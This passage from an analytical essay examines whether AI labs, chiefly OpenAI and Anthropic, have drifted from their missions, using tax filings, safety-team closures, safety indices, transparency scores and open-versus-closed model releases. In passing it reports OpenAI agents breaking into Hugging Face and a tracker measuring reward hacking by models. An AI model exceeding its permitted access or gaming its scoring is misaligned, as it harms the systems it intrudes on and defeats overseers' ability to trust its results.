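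Amodei's proposal follows the reasoning of version 3.0. Anthropic offers to act alone where that requires relatively little sacrifice, but makes the larger sacrifices depend on others. This could be a convenient way to avoid slowing down, and a coordinated slowdown might also protect the leading labs from challengers. But the evaluators would provide reliable evidence of what rivals are doing, which conditional promises need.

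Outside reviewers' usefulness depends on who chooses them and what they may publish. The rules in Anthropic's policy are a reasonable start. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and they may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential details. But Anthropic is required to use them only when a report on a highly capable model is heavily redacted, and they cannot stop a release.

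## How to measure drift at an AI lab

Even an outside evaluator working inside a lab would have to decide what counts as drift. Microfinance researchers long measured drift by average loan size, which can rise even when a lender hasn't abandoned the poor. Measures of drift at AI labs have similar problems, and many use information the labs publish about themselves.

### What a usable indicator needs

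An indicator of drift needs a baseline date, because the choice of starting point can change the result. People who use the indicator should also decide in advance which direction of change counts as drift. Otherwise a critic could treat a growing safety budget as proof that the models have become more dangerous, and a shrinking one as proof of neglect. The data should come from a source the lab doesn't control, such as court testimony. Users should also state what other than drift would produce the same change, and how to test that explanation.

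One possible indicator is the share of a lab's technical staff who work full time on safety. Suppose a lab had 40 such people out of 400 in 2023 and 150 out of 3,000 in 2026. Their number almost quadrupled, but their share fell from 10% to 5%. Unless someone decided in 2023 which measure mattered, the lab and its critics can each cite the one that supports their case. The share could also have fallen without drift if product teams took over some of the safety work. Researchers could check this by interviewing former employees.

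### OpenAI's mission in its tax filings

American charities describe their mission in a yearly tax return that anyone can read. OpenAI writes the text itself, but it has to file and cannot withdraw old versions. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) collects the wording for each tax year. The table gives the main phrases.

| Tax years | Purpose | Safety | Money and openness |
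|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | "advance digital intelligence" in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" | "help the world build safe AI technology" | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; "openly share our plans and capabilities" |
| 2018–2019 | Same | Same | Drops the sentence on openly sharing plans |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" | Same | Same as 2018–2019 |
| 2021 | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence that benefits humanity" | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Same as 2018–2019 |
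| 2022–2023 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" | Same as 2021 | Same as 2018–2019 |
| 2024 | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | None | None |

Gioino counts six changes, but there are six versions and so only five changes. She also writes that "safely" was in every earlier filing, but it first appeared in 2022. Compared with 2021, dropping the word only undoes a later addition. Dropping "safe AI technology" is more serious, because the filings had mentioned safe AI in some form from the beginning.

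The 2024 version also dropped the clause about financial return, which had been in every earlier version. This is probably the most relevant change for a company accused of putting profit first. But OpenAI had been selling equity to investors since 2019, so the clause had been hard to defend for years. The wording changed long after the conduct did, which makes the wording a poor early warning of drift.

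The rival explanation is that OpenAI simply wanted a shorter text. Its 2018 charter stated the mission in almost the same words as the 2024 filing and dealt with safety separately. OpenAI said that its words and approach had changed "to serve the same goal". Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who first noticed the change, objects that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if neither mission mentions it. In 2025, California imposed conditions that partly address his objection by requiring directors to put the mission first in safety decisions. But because the state imposed them, they don't show what OpenAI chose to say about its mission, as the tax form does.

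### Counting words in OpenAI's public statements

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied how OpenAI wrote about ethics and safety from December 2015 to July 2025. They collected 424 articles from its website and 30 research publications that used some form of the word "ethics". They used software to group related words, such as "safe" and "safety", into 75 concepts, count them by year, and sort common phrases into themes. They also read the passages about ethics.

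Only 16 of the web articles (3.8%) mentioned ethics. The article with the most mentions announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included the word. Ethics appeared in 17.2% of the 180 research publications they checked, usually in passing. The table shows how often some of the concepts appeared in the web articles.

| Concept | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
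| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Safe, safety | 16 | 121 | 24 | 384 | 687 |
| Risk | 0 | 19 | 12 | 203 | 386 |
| Benefit humanity | 0 | 4 | 3 | 18 | 18 |
| Policy | 143 | 27 | 11 | 92 | 122 |

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety, neglected questions of justice and moved considerably away from its initial mission. They call this ethics-washing, the use of ethical language to protect a reputation rather than limit conduct.

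The counts only weakly support the claim about the mission. OpenAI's web articles never used the word "ethics" before 2019, so the company had no early commitment to that vocabulary to abandon. The figures are also raw totals, which rise when a company publishes more. OpenAI mentioned safety far more in 2024, when it disbanded its Superalignment team, than in 2017, so mentions of safety are a poor measure of loyalty to the mission.

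Words can also change their meaning. In 2017, most of the 143 uses of "policy" had its technical meaning in reinforcement learning, the rule by which a model chooses its actions. By 2023 the word usually referred to governance. The researchers also found that OpenAI had changed the label on an old article from "Safety & Alignment" to "Safety", so anyone using such labels needs archived copies. The study is better evidence of how OpenAI wants people to think about AI than of what the company does.

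### The compute pledge and the disbanded teams

How a lab allocates its resources is harder to fake than what it says. In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had at the time, to be used over four years. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing several unnamed people, that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never come close to providing a fifth. Jan Leike also wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI is not known to have published how much the team received.

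Even with full records, the promise would be hard to check. If OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023, a fifth could mean 20,000 chips for all four years, or one year's use of 20,000 chips spread over four years, which is 5,000 at a time. If OpenAI had ten times as many chips by 2026, 20,000 would be 2% of them. A better promise would have named a share of each year's computing power and someone outside the company to confirm it.

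The *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety teams that OpenAI closed in about two years. It closed Superalignment first, then AGI Readiness in late 2024, Mission Alignment in early 2026, and Preparedness shortly before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its work. OpenAI moved the remaining Superalignment researchers into other research groups and gave most of the Mission Alignment staff new jobs. It had created Mission Alignment only a few months after closing Superalignment, so a list of closures alone overstates the loss. But scattered researchers have no shared budget and no leader who can object on their behalf.

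A lab's published research also indicates its priorities. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six universities, and found that the companies' work increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. That shift would fit a mission of preventing disasters from powerful models better than one that includes protecting people from products already in use, so here too evaluators need to decide in advance which direction of change counts as drift.

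### Outside ratings

The best-known rating is the *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3. They gave Anthropic a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3), OpenAI a C (2.28), Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The French company Mistral came last. On existential safety, the area closest to the labs' founding missions, Anthropic and OpenAI both received a D+.

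OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition, but it missed the 2.3 needed for another C+ by only 0.02 points. The institute had also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and either could have lowered the grade without any change in conduct. The experts ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad testing, which suggests that such testing survived the earlier team closures. The evidence probably predates the end of the Preparedness team.

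The grades also measure companies against the experts' standards rather than each company's own mission. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized. Mistral, which lets users download and modify its models, said the framework didn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. A company can therefore score badly because it disagrees with the institute, even if it hasn't drifted from its own mission.

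Tests of the models themselves can rank the labs differently. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a public tracker that the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It includes tests of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases and two Anthropic models in 4.1%. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter also leads the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, but Gray Swan says it funds these tests independently and controls the findings. The tracker is too new to show drift, but it could provide a baseline for later years.

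### Promises and lobbying positions

A fair test of whether a lab keeps its promises would begin with a list of every promise in force on the baseline date. Observers would record whether the lab had kept, changed or broken each one, or whether it was not yet due. Without such a list, critics and labs can each count only the promises that support their case. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached certain dangers.

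OpenAI's September 2026 promise to admit outside evaluators looks better. By November, Zvi Mowshowitz was describing them as "somewhat embedded" (*AI #195*), and in *AI #197* he wrote that OpenAI was allowing "at least some form" of them. That is quick for a company, but an observer could record the promise as partly kept at most.

Lobbying shows whether a lab supports rules that would bind it. Altman asked Congress for regulation in 2023. The next year, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required outside audits, incident reports and safety plans. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* that the company lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, which he did. In April 2026, OpenAI itself proposed audits and incident reports. Nemitz (2026), in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the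 Intelligence Age'*, sees the same pattern in Europe, where an investigation by two campaign groups found that OpenAI and other companies had helped weaken a code of practice for AI models.

Salvaggio offers a kinder explanation, that OpenAI objected to regulation by a single state or to the details of the bill. The first of these is less convincing because, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked Newsom to strengthen SB 53, a state law passed in 2025, with shutdown controls and independent audits. It may have changed its mind because of the incident, or because a state investigation had made opposition riskier. Anthropic asked for amendments to SB 1047, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and later endorsed SB 53. Support for regulation is not always a sacrifice, since large labs can gain from rules that smaller rivals would struggle to follow.

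### AI Now's comparison of three companies

In a study for the AI Now Institute, a research group, Lévesque compared the legal structures of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic with what the companies did, especially as they raised capital and prepared to sell shares. The institute published the study on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. In *Coming Soon* (2026), which announced the study, she wrote that legal structure alone doesn't force a company to follow its mission, because such structures cannot withstand financial pressure. She expects public listings to weaken the mission further, though they also give activists new rights as shareholders.

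Three companies are enough to show that a structure doesn't guarantee good conduct, since that takes only one clear failure under the structure. They are too few to show that structure makes no difference, or that financial interest always prevails. Only one company has each structure at a time, so nobody can separate the effect of Anthropic's trust from the effect of its founders.

Suppose structure matters a great deal. An ordinary company puts profit first in 90% of serious conflicts with its mission, and a company with special safeguards does so in 60%. If observers see one conflict at Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic each, the chance that profit wins all three is

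0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.32

If structure made no difference and every company put profit first 90% of the time, the chance of profit coming first in all three conflicts would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73. That outcome would therefore favour the view that structure makes no difference, but only by a little over two to one. Researchers would learn more from many conflicts at each company, including those in which the company put its mission first. They can also compare OpenAI before and after its changes of structure, although its size and market changed at the same time.

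### A scorecard for OpenAI and Anthropic

The scorecard below combines several indicators and tracks change since 2023, the year OpenAI made its compute pledge and Anthropic published its first scaling policy. An entry of +1 means movement toward the mission, −1 means movement away, and 0 means no clear movement. A question mark means the evidence is uncertain or has a plausible rival explanation.

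| Indicator | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | −1? Tax filing drops safety and the clause on financial return | 0. No known change in its charter's purpose |
| Promise to pause | −1. Weakened | −1. General promise removed in 2026 |
| Resources for safety | −1? Team closed; promised computing power reportedly never delivered | No data. No comparable pledge |
| Support for binding rules | 0? Opposed SB 1047, later asked for stronger rules | +1? Endorsed SB 53 |
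| Costly restraint | +1? Shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | +1. Kept two limits on military use and lost the Pentagon as a customer |

The total is the sum of each entry multiplied by its weight. The weights add up to 100%, and a missing entry counts as 0.

| Weights | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 20% on each indicator | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| 60% on the promise to pause, 10% on each of the others | −0.7 | −0.4 |
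| 60% on costly restraint, 10% on each of the others | +0.3 | +0.6 |

The verdict on each lab depends on how much weight promises and sacrifices get. Someone who cares most about promises would conclude that both labs have drifted, while someone who cares most about sacrifices would conclude that neither has. Both positions are reasonable, because broken promises are easy to verify and sacrifices show what a lab will give up for its mission.

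Anthropic scores higher in all three cases, but this depends on the uncertain entries. Three of them would become 0 if OpenAI's new wording only shortened the text, OpenAI's safety work continued in other teams, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 for commercial reasons. If Anthropic's safety spending has also fallen behind its growth, its missing entry would become −1. With equal weights, OpenAI would then score 0 and Anthropic −0.2. Better evidence on these points would therefore do more to settle the ranking than debating the weights.

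The choice of rows also matters, because omitting an indicator gives it a weight of zero. A row for military rules would lower both labs' totals, since both loosened those rules in 2024. The experts behind the Future of Life Institute's index also criticized Anthropic's military work, despite the limits the company defended.

### Gaming, selective disclosure and the missing counterfactual

Once a lab knows how others will judge it, it can improve its score without improving its conduct. OpenAI could easily put "safely" back into its next tax filing. A lab could also train its models on the kinds of tests used in a public tracker. The Future of Life Institute (2026) wants its index to create "reputational pressure", but the stronger that pressure is, the more reason companies have to game the index. Observers can reduce the problem by giving more weight to indicators that are hard to fake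 and by changing the specific tests each year while keeping the categories the same.

Labs also choose much of what outsiders see. If a lab faced ten conflicts between safety and sales, put safety first in three and announced only those three, its public record would look perfect. Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey, NDTV reported, so the experts judged them on public material alone. Courts and regulators can get information that a lab would rather withhold. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission formally demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and safeguards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. As a listed company, Anthropic must also disclose more to investors, which Lévesque considers one of the main new ways to hold it to its commitments.

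Even complete information about a lab would not show what it would have done without investors or under another legal form. Researchers usually estimate this with a comparison group, as they did with the hospitals that stayed nonprofit. Comparing AI labs with one another can hide drift, because they compete for the same customers and capital and may drift together. Four of them weakened their promises to pause, so a comparison among those four would find little difference even if all had drifted a long way. Comparing each lab with its own earlier statements avoids this problem and can show how far the lab has moved, but not how much of that movement its investors caused.

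## From open publication to closed models

A lab's conduct is easiest to compare with its earlier statements when outsiders can observe that conduct, as they can with publication. In its first years OpenAI promised to share its work widely, but it now keeps its most capable models closed and sells access to them. Whether this counts as mission drift depends on why OpenAI changed and whether openness was ever part of its mission.

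### What a lab can open

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that a lab adjusts during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, modify it or remove its safeguards, and the lab cannot take the weights back. Labs can also share other things, and the commercial reasons for and against sharing differ for each.

| What a lab can share | What outsiders can do with it | Commercial reason to share | Commercial reason to withhold |
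|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Learn the methods | Attracts researchers who want to publish | Rivals can copy the methods |
| Code | Repeat and build on the work | Outside developers improve it | Saves rivals engineering work |
| Training data | Check what the model learned from | Reassures some business customers | Reveals costly sources and invites copyright suits |
| Weights | Run and modify the model | Draws developers to the company's other products | Other companies can sell the same model |
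| Training details, such as model size and computing power | Estimate costs and reproduce the model | Very little | Shows rivals what works |
| Access through a website or programming interface | Use the model within the lab's limits | Brings in revenue | Rivals can train their own models on its answers |

Suppose a lab charges $10 for an amount of text that costs it $4 to generate. If it releases the weights, another company can offer the same model for $5, because that company has no training costs to recover. The lab has to match the price, and its margin falls from $6 to $1. A company that earns its money from advertising or chips would lose much less.

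Companies often call a model open source when they have released only the weights. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also requires the code and either the training data or detailed information about it. "Open-weight" is the more accurate term for a model released without these.

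### How OpenAI closed its models

OpenAI promised in its certificate of incorporation, signed on December 8, 2015, to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The certificate, which accompanies OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) as a California charity, gives no criteria for deciding when open sourcing is applicable.

Less than a month later, Ilya Sutskever gave Elon Musk a reason for OpenAI to become less open. He argued that if AI suddenly began to improve very fast, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI meant everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science". According to the text at Internal Tech Emails, he added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for recruitment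 in the short and possibly medium term. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, after Musk sued the company.

When OpenAI applied for tax exemption in September 2016, it told the Internal Revenue Service that regularly sharing its research with the public was "central to the mission of OpenAI", according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It also wrote that it would release software under open-source licences and that it did not plan to play any role in developing commercial products.

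OpenAI first held back a major model, GPT-2, on safety grounds in February 2019. GPT-2 could continue a passage of text fairly convincingly, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a paper describing the model's architecture and size, 1.5 billion weights, but released only a much smaller version. Larger versions followed in May and August. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

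OpenAI again published a detailed paper for GPT-3 in 2020, but it did not release the weights and sold access through a programming interface. It gave three reasons: revenue would pay for its research, the model was too large for most people to run, and controlling access would make it easier to stop misuse. In September 2020 it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the underlying model.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a technical report of about 100 pages that left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, computing power, training data and training method. It cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

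OpenAI partly reversed course in 2025. In January, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model, Sam Altman wrote that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing models openly. In August OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. It did not release their training data, and it launched the more capable GPT-5 as a closed model two days later.

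In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts but did not release the model that wrote them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so mathematicians can verify those results without access to the model. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

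A count of papers would show little of this history. Wilfley and colleagues found 137 OpenAI preprints and 43 publications on the company's own site from its founding to July 2025. The GPT-4 report counts the same as the GPT-3 paper in such a total, although it contains far less information that other researchers could use to build a model.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral

In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind GPT and most other language models. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had since toughened its review of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher told the newspaper he could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers now.

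Google DeepMind has also changed what it publishes with its papers. In 2021 it released the code for AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In May 2024 it published a paper on AlphaFold 3 without the code, while a sister company was using the system to develop drugs. Scientists protested, and that November the company released the code and let academics apply for the weights.

Meta began releasing the weights of its Llama models in 2023, though its licence required the very largest companies to ask permission. Mark Zuckerberg argued that wider use would lead outside developers to improve Llama, as Linåker and colleagues recount. He also pointed out in 2024 that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so releasing them would not undercut its revenue. But in July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

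In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama with Muse Spark and did not release the new model's weights. Four months later it released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model, and Zuckerberg urged the United States to lower barriers for such models, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026). Meta never had a founding promise to be open, so these changes look more like ordinary changes in company strategy than mission drift.

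Mistral has mostly released the weights of its smaller models and sold access to its larger ones. It began in 2023 with Mistral 7B, which anyone could download and use commercially, and in early 2024 it offered Mistral Large only through paid access. It later made an exception and released the weights of Mistral Large 3. A company that does both can attract developers with the free models and fund training with revenue from the closed ones.

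### Why some nonprofits stay open

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit started by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, has released the weights, training data, code and intermediate training versions of its OLMo models. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. It released its own models and a large training dataset, and became a nonprofit institute in 2023.

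Their funding makes it easier for Ai2 and EleutherAI to release their models openly. Ai2 has relied on Paul Allen's fortune and, more recently, on grants from the National Science Foundation and Nvidia. EleutherAI has used computing power donated by technology companies. Neither would lose much revenue if someone else ran its models, and their funders want others to use the work. Nvidia also sells more chips when more people can train and run models.

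Ai2 and EleutherAI publish their models, but those models are well behind the frontier, which makes them both less dangerous and less valuable. A lab could release such models whether it feared misuse or competitors, so their openness doesn't show which motive led the larger labs to close theirs. Nonprofit status doesn't guarantee openness either, since OpenAI decided to withhold GPT-2 a month before it announced its for-profit subsidiary.

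### Scores on the transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their main models and how they build, sell and monitor them. Researchers at Stanford and other universities give a company one point for each of 100 pieces of information it makes public. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 companies.

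| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The fall in scores since 2024 overstates the loss of transparency, because the researchers made many of the indicators harder to meet. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. Mistral's 37-point drop also reflects a change of model, since the researchers scored the open-weight Mistral 7B in 2024 and the closed Mistral Medium 3 in 2025.

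Rankings are a somewhat better guide because every company faced the same questions in a given year. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) shows that, among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second-to-last in 2025. Some of this change clearly reflects conduct. For example, Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

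In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to prepare a report on their own practices, but 30% did in 2025. Anthropic was among those that did not, so the researchers compiled its report from public sources and let it respond to the draft scores.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything and still sell models. But IBM estimated that the model it submitted cost only $10 million in total, and a rival would gain much less from its details than from those of a model that cost hundreds of times as much. Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about the models that probably used the most computing power.

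DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released their model weights publicly, but their scores still ranked in the bottom half, partly because the companies disclosed little about risks or how people used the models.

### A test of danger against competition

Labs give two main reasons for closing their models. Open models could help people cause harm, and published details could help rivals catch up. A lab may believe both, but the two reasons predict somewhat different behaviour.

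| Question | If danger is the main reason | If competition is the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| What does the lab withhold? | Whatever would help someone cause harm | Whatever would help a rival build or sell a similar model |
| When does it release it? | Once it has evidence that the danger is low | Once the information no longer gives it an advantage |
| Does it still share safety findings? | Yes, including with rivals | Mainly when they make it look good |

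OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 fits the explanation that labs withhold models because they are dangerous fairly well. OpenAI withheld the full weights, which people could have used to generate fake text in bulk, but published the model's size and architecture, which a rival would have wanted to know. It shared what it learned about misuse and how to detect machine-written text. It had no product based on GPT-2 to protect, and it released the full model four months after Microsoft's first investment, when it had more commercial reason to be secretive than when it first withheld the weights in February.

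The timing of GPT-2's release is weak evidence of whether OpenAI had withheld the model to prevent harm or to protect its competitive advantage. By August 2019, two recent graduates had built a model of the same size with about $50,000 worth of computing power. Once others can reproduce a model, withholding it does less for either purpose, so both explanations predict a release. Some researchers suspected that OpenAI also wanted publicity, since a model that its makers called too dangerous to release got far more attention than an ordinary one. OpenAI was probably sincere in its worry, though it overestimated the harm GPT-2 would do.

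Competition explains OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 better than safety does. The number of weights would have been of little use to criminals, since only OpenAI could run the model, but a rival could have used it to plan its own. The day after the launch, Sutskever told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change. This is unusually good evidence, because he was admitting to the less flattering motive.

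OpenAI kept publishing safety findings. The GPT-4 report came with a long account of the model's dangers and of tests by outside experts, including answers the model gave before OpenAI trained it to refuse. In this respect, OpenAI looks like a company worried about danger.

The 2025 index shows the same division at two of the largest labs. The table gives the share of available points each lab earned in five areas.

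| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of training data | 8% | 25% | 33% | 33% |
| Computing power | 0% | 0% | 11% | 22% |
| Basic facts about the model | 0% | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| Risks | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 80% | 80% | 40% | 0% |

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed much more about risks and safeguards than about how they built their models. Labs that feared competition but still cared about safety would be expected to do this. The pattern also fits a broader version of the argument that publication is dangerous, in which any published advance speeds up the race to build powerful AI. Anthropic gave that reason in 2023 for generally not publishing its research on making models more capable. It never promised to publish everything, so its secrecy does not depart from an earlier position, but the policy also suits its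 commercial interests.

Neither version of the danger explanation accounts for everything the labs withhold. OpenAI earned only 14% of the points for impact, which includes a model's largest business customers and how many people use the products built on it. Keeping such information secret does little to prevent a disaster or slow a race, so the motive is probably commercial. Copyright suits are a separate reason for secrecy about training data, as Wan and colleagues note, because a list of sources could help plaintiffs.

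Google DeepMind's reported handling of safety findings is more troubling. One employee told the Financial Times that the company had stopped research showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than rivals, especially GPT-4. The employee said it had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like retaliation against OpenAI. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security weaknesses. If the employee is right, Google DeepMind withheld findings that users and other labs could have used to make models safer, and fear of misuse would rarely justify that. Google also published the technical report and safety documentation for Gemini 2.5 well after people began using the model, and British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

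OpenAI's open-weight models of 2025 partly fit both the safety and the commercial explanations for keeping models closed. OpenAI delayed their release for further safety checks. It also retrained a version to be as dangerous as it could make it, and concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk. But it released the models after DeepSeek and others had already made strong models available for free, when keeping models of that quality closed would have protected little revenue.

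### Whether openness was ever part of the mission

OpenAI tells its critics that openness was only ever a means. On this view, publishing everything made sense while AI was weak but would have been irresponsible once the models could do serious harm. Sutskever's 2016 email is good evidence that at least one founder held this view before OpenAI had any product or outside investors. The words "when applicable" in the certificate also allowed for it. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, while sharing safety research would become more important.

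This defence better supports the claim that OpenAI kept to its mission than the claim that it kept its promises. The email was private, and its case for openness for the time being rested partly on hiring. Eight months later OpenAI told the tax authorities that sharing research was central to its mission, without warning that it expected to share less. Recruits and donors who relied on its public statements had good reason to think that openness was a lasting commitment. Musk's reply of "Yup" weakens his own complaint, but the public had not agreed to the plan in the email.

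In the email, Sutskever also argued only for withholding science that could help someone build unsafe AI. He did not mention protecting a product from competitors. If OpenAI had closed GPT-4 purely for safety, the decision would have been consistent with his plan. But Sutskever said in 2023 that competition mattered more at the time, which makes GPT-4 a better example of drift than GPT-2.

A company can give up one means of pursuing its mission without giving up the mission, but it then needs another. Sutskever's version of openness still requires that everyone benefit from the results. The mathematics manuscripts come close to meeting that requirement, since anyone can read and use them, and OpenAI also offers a free version of ChatGPT. However, who benefits from OpenAI's most capable models depends on the access rules and prices it sets.
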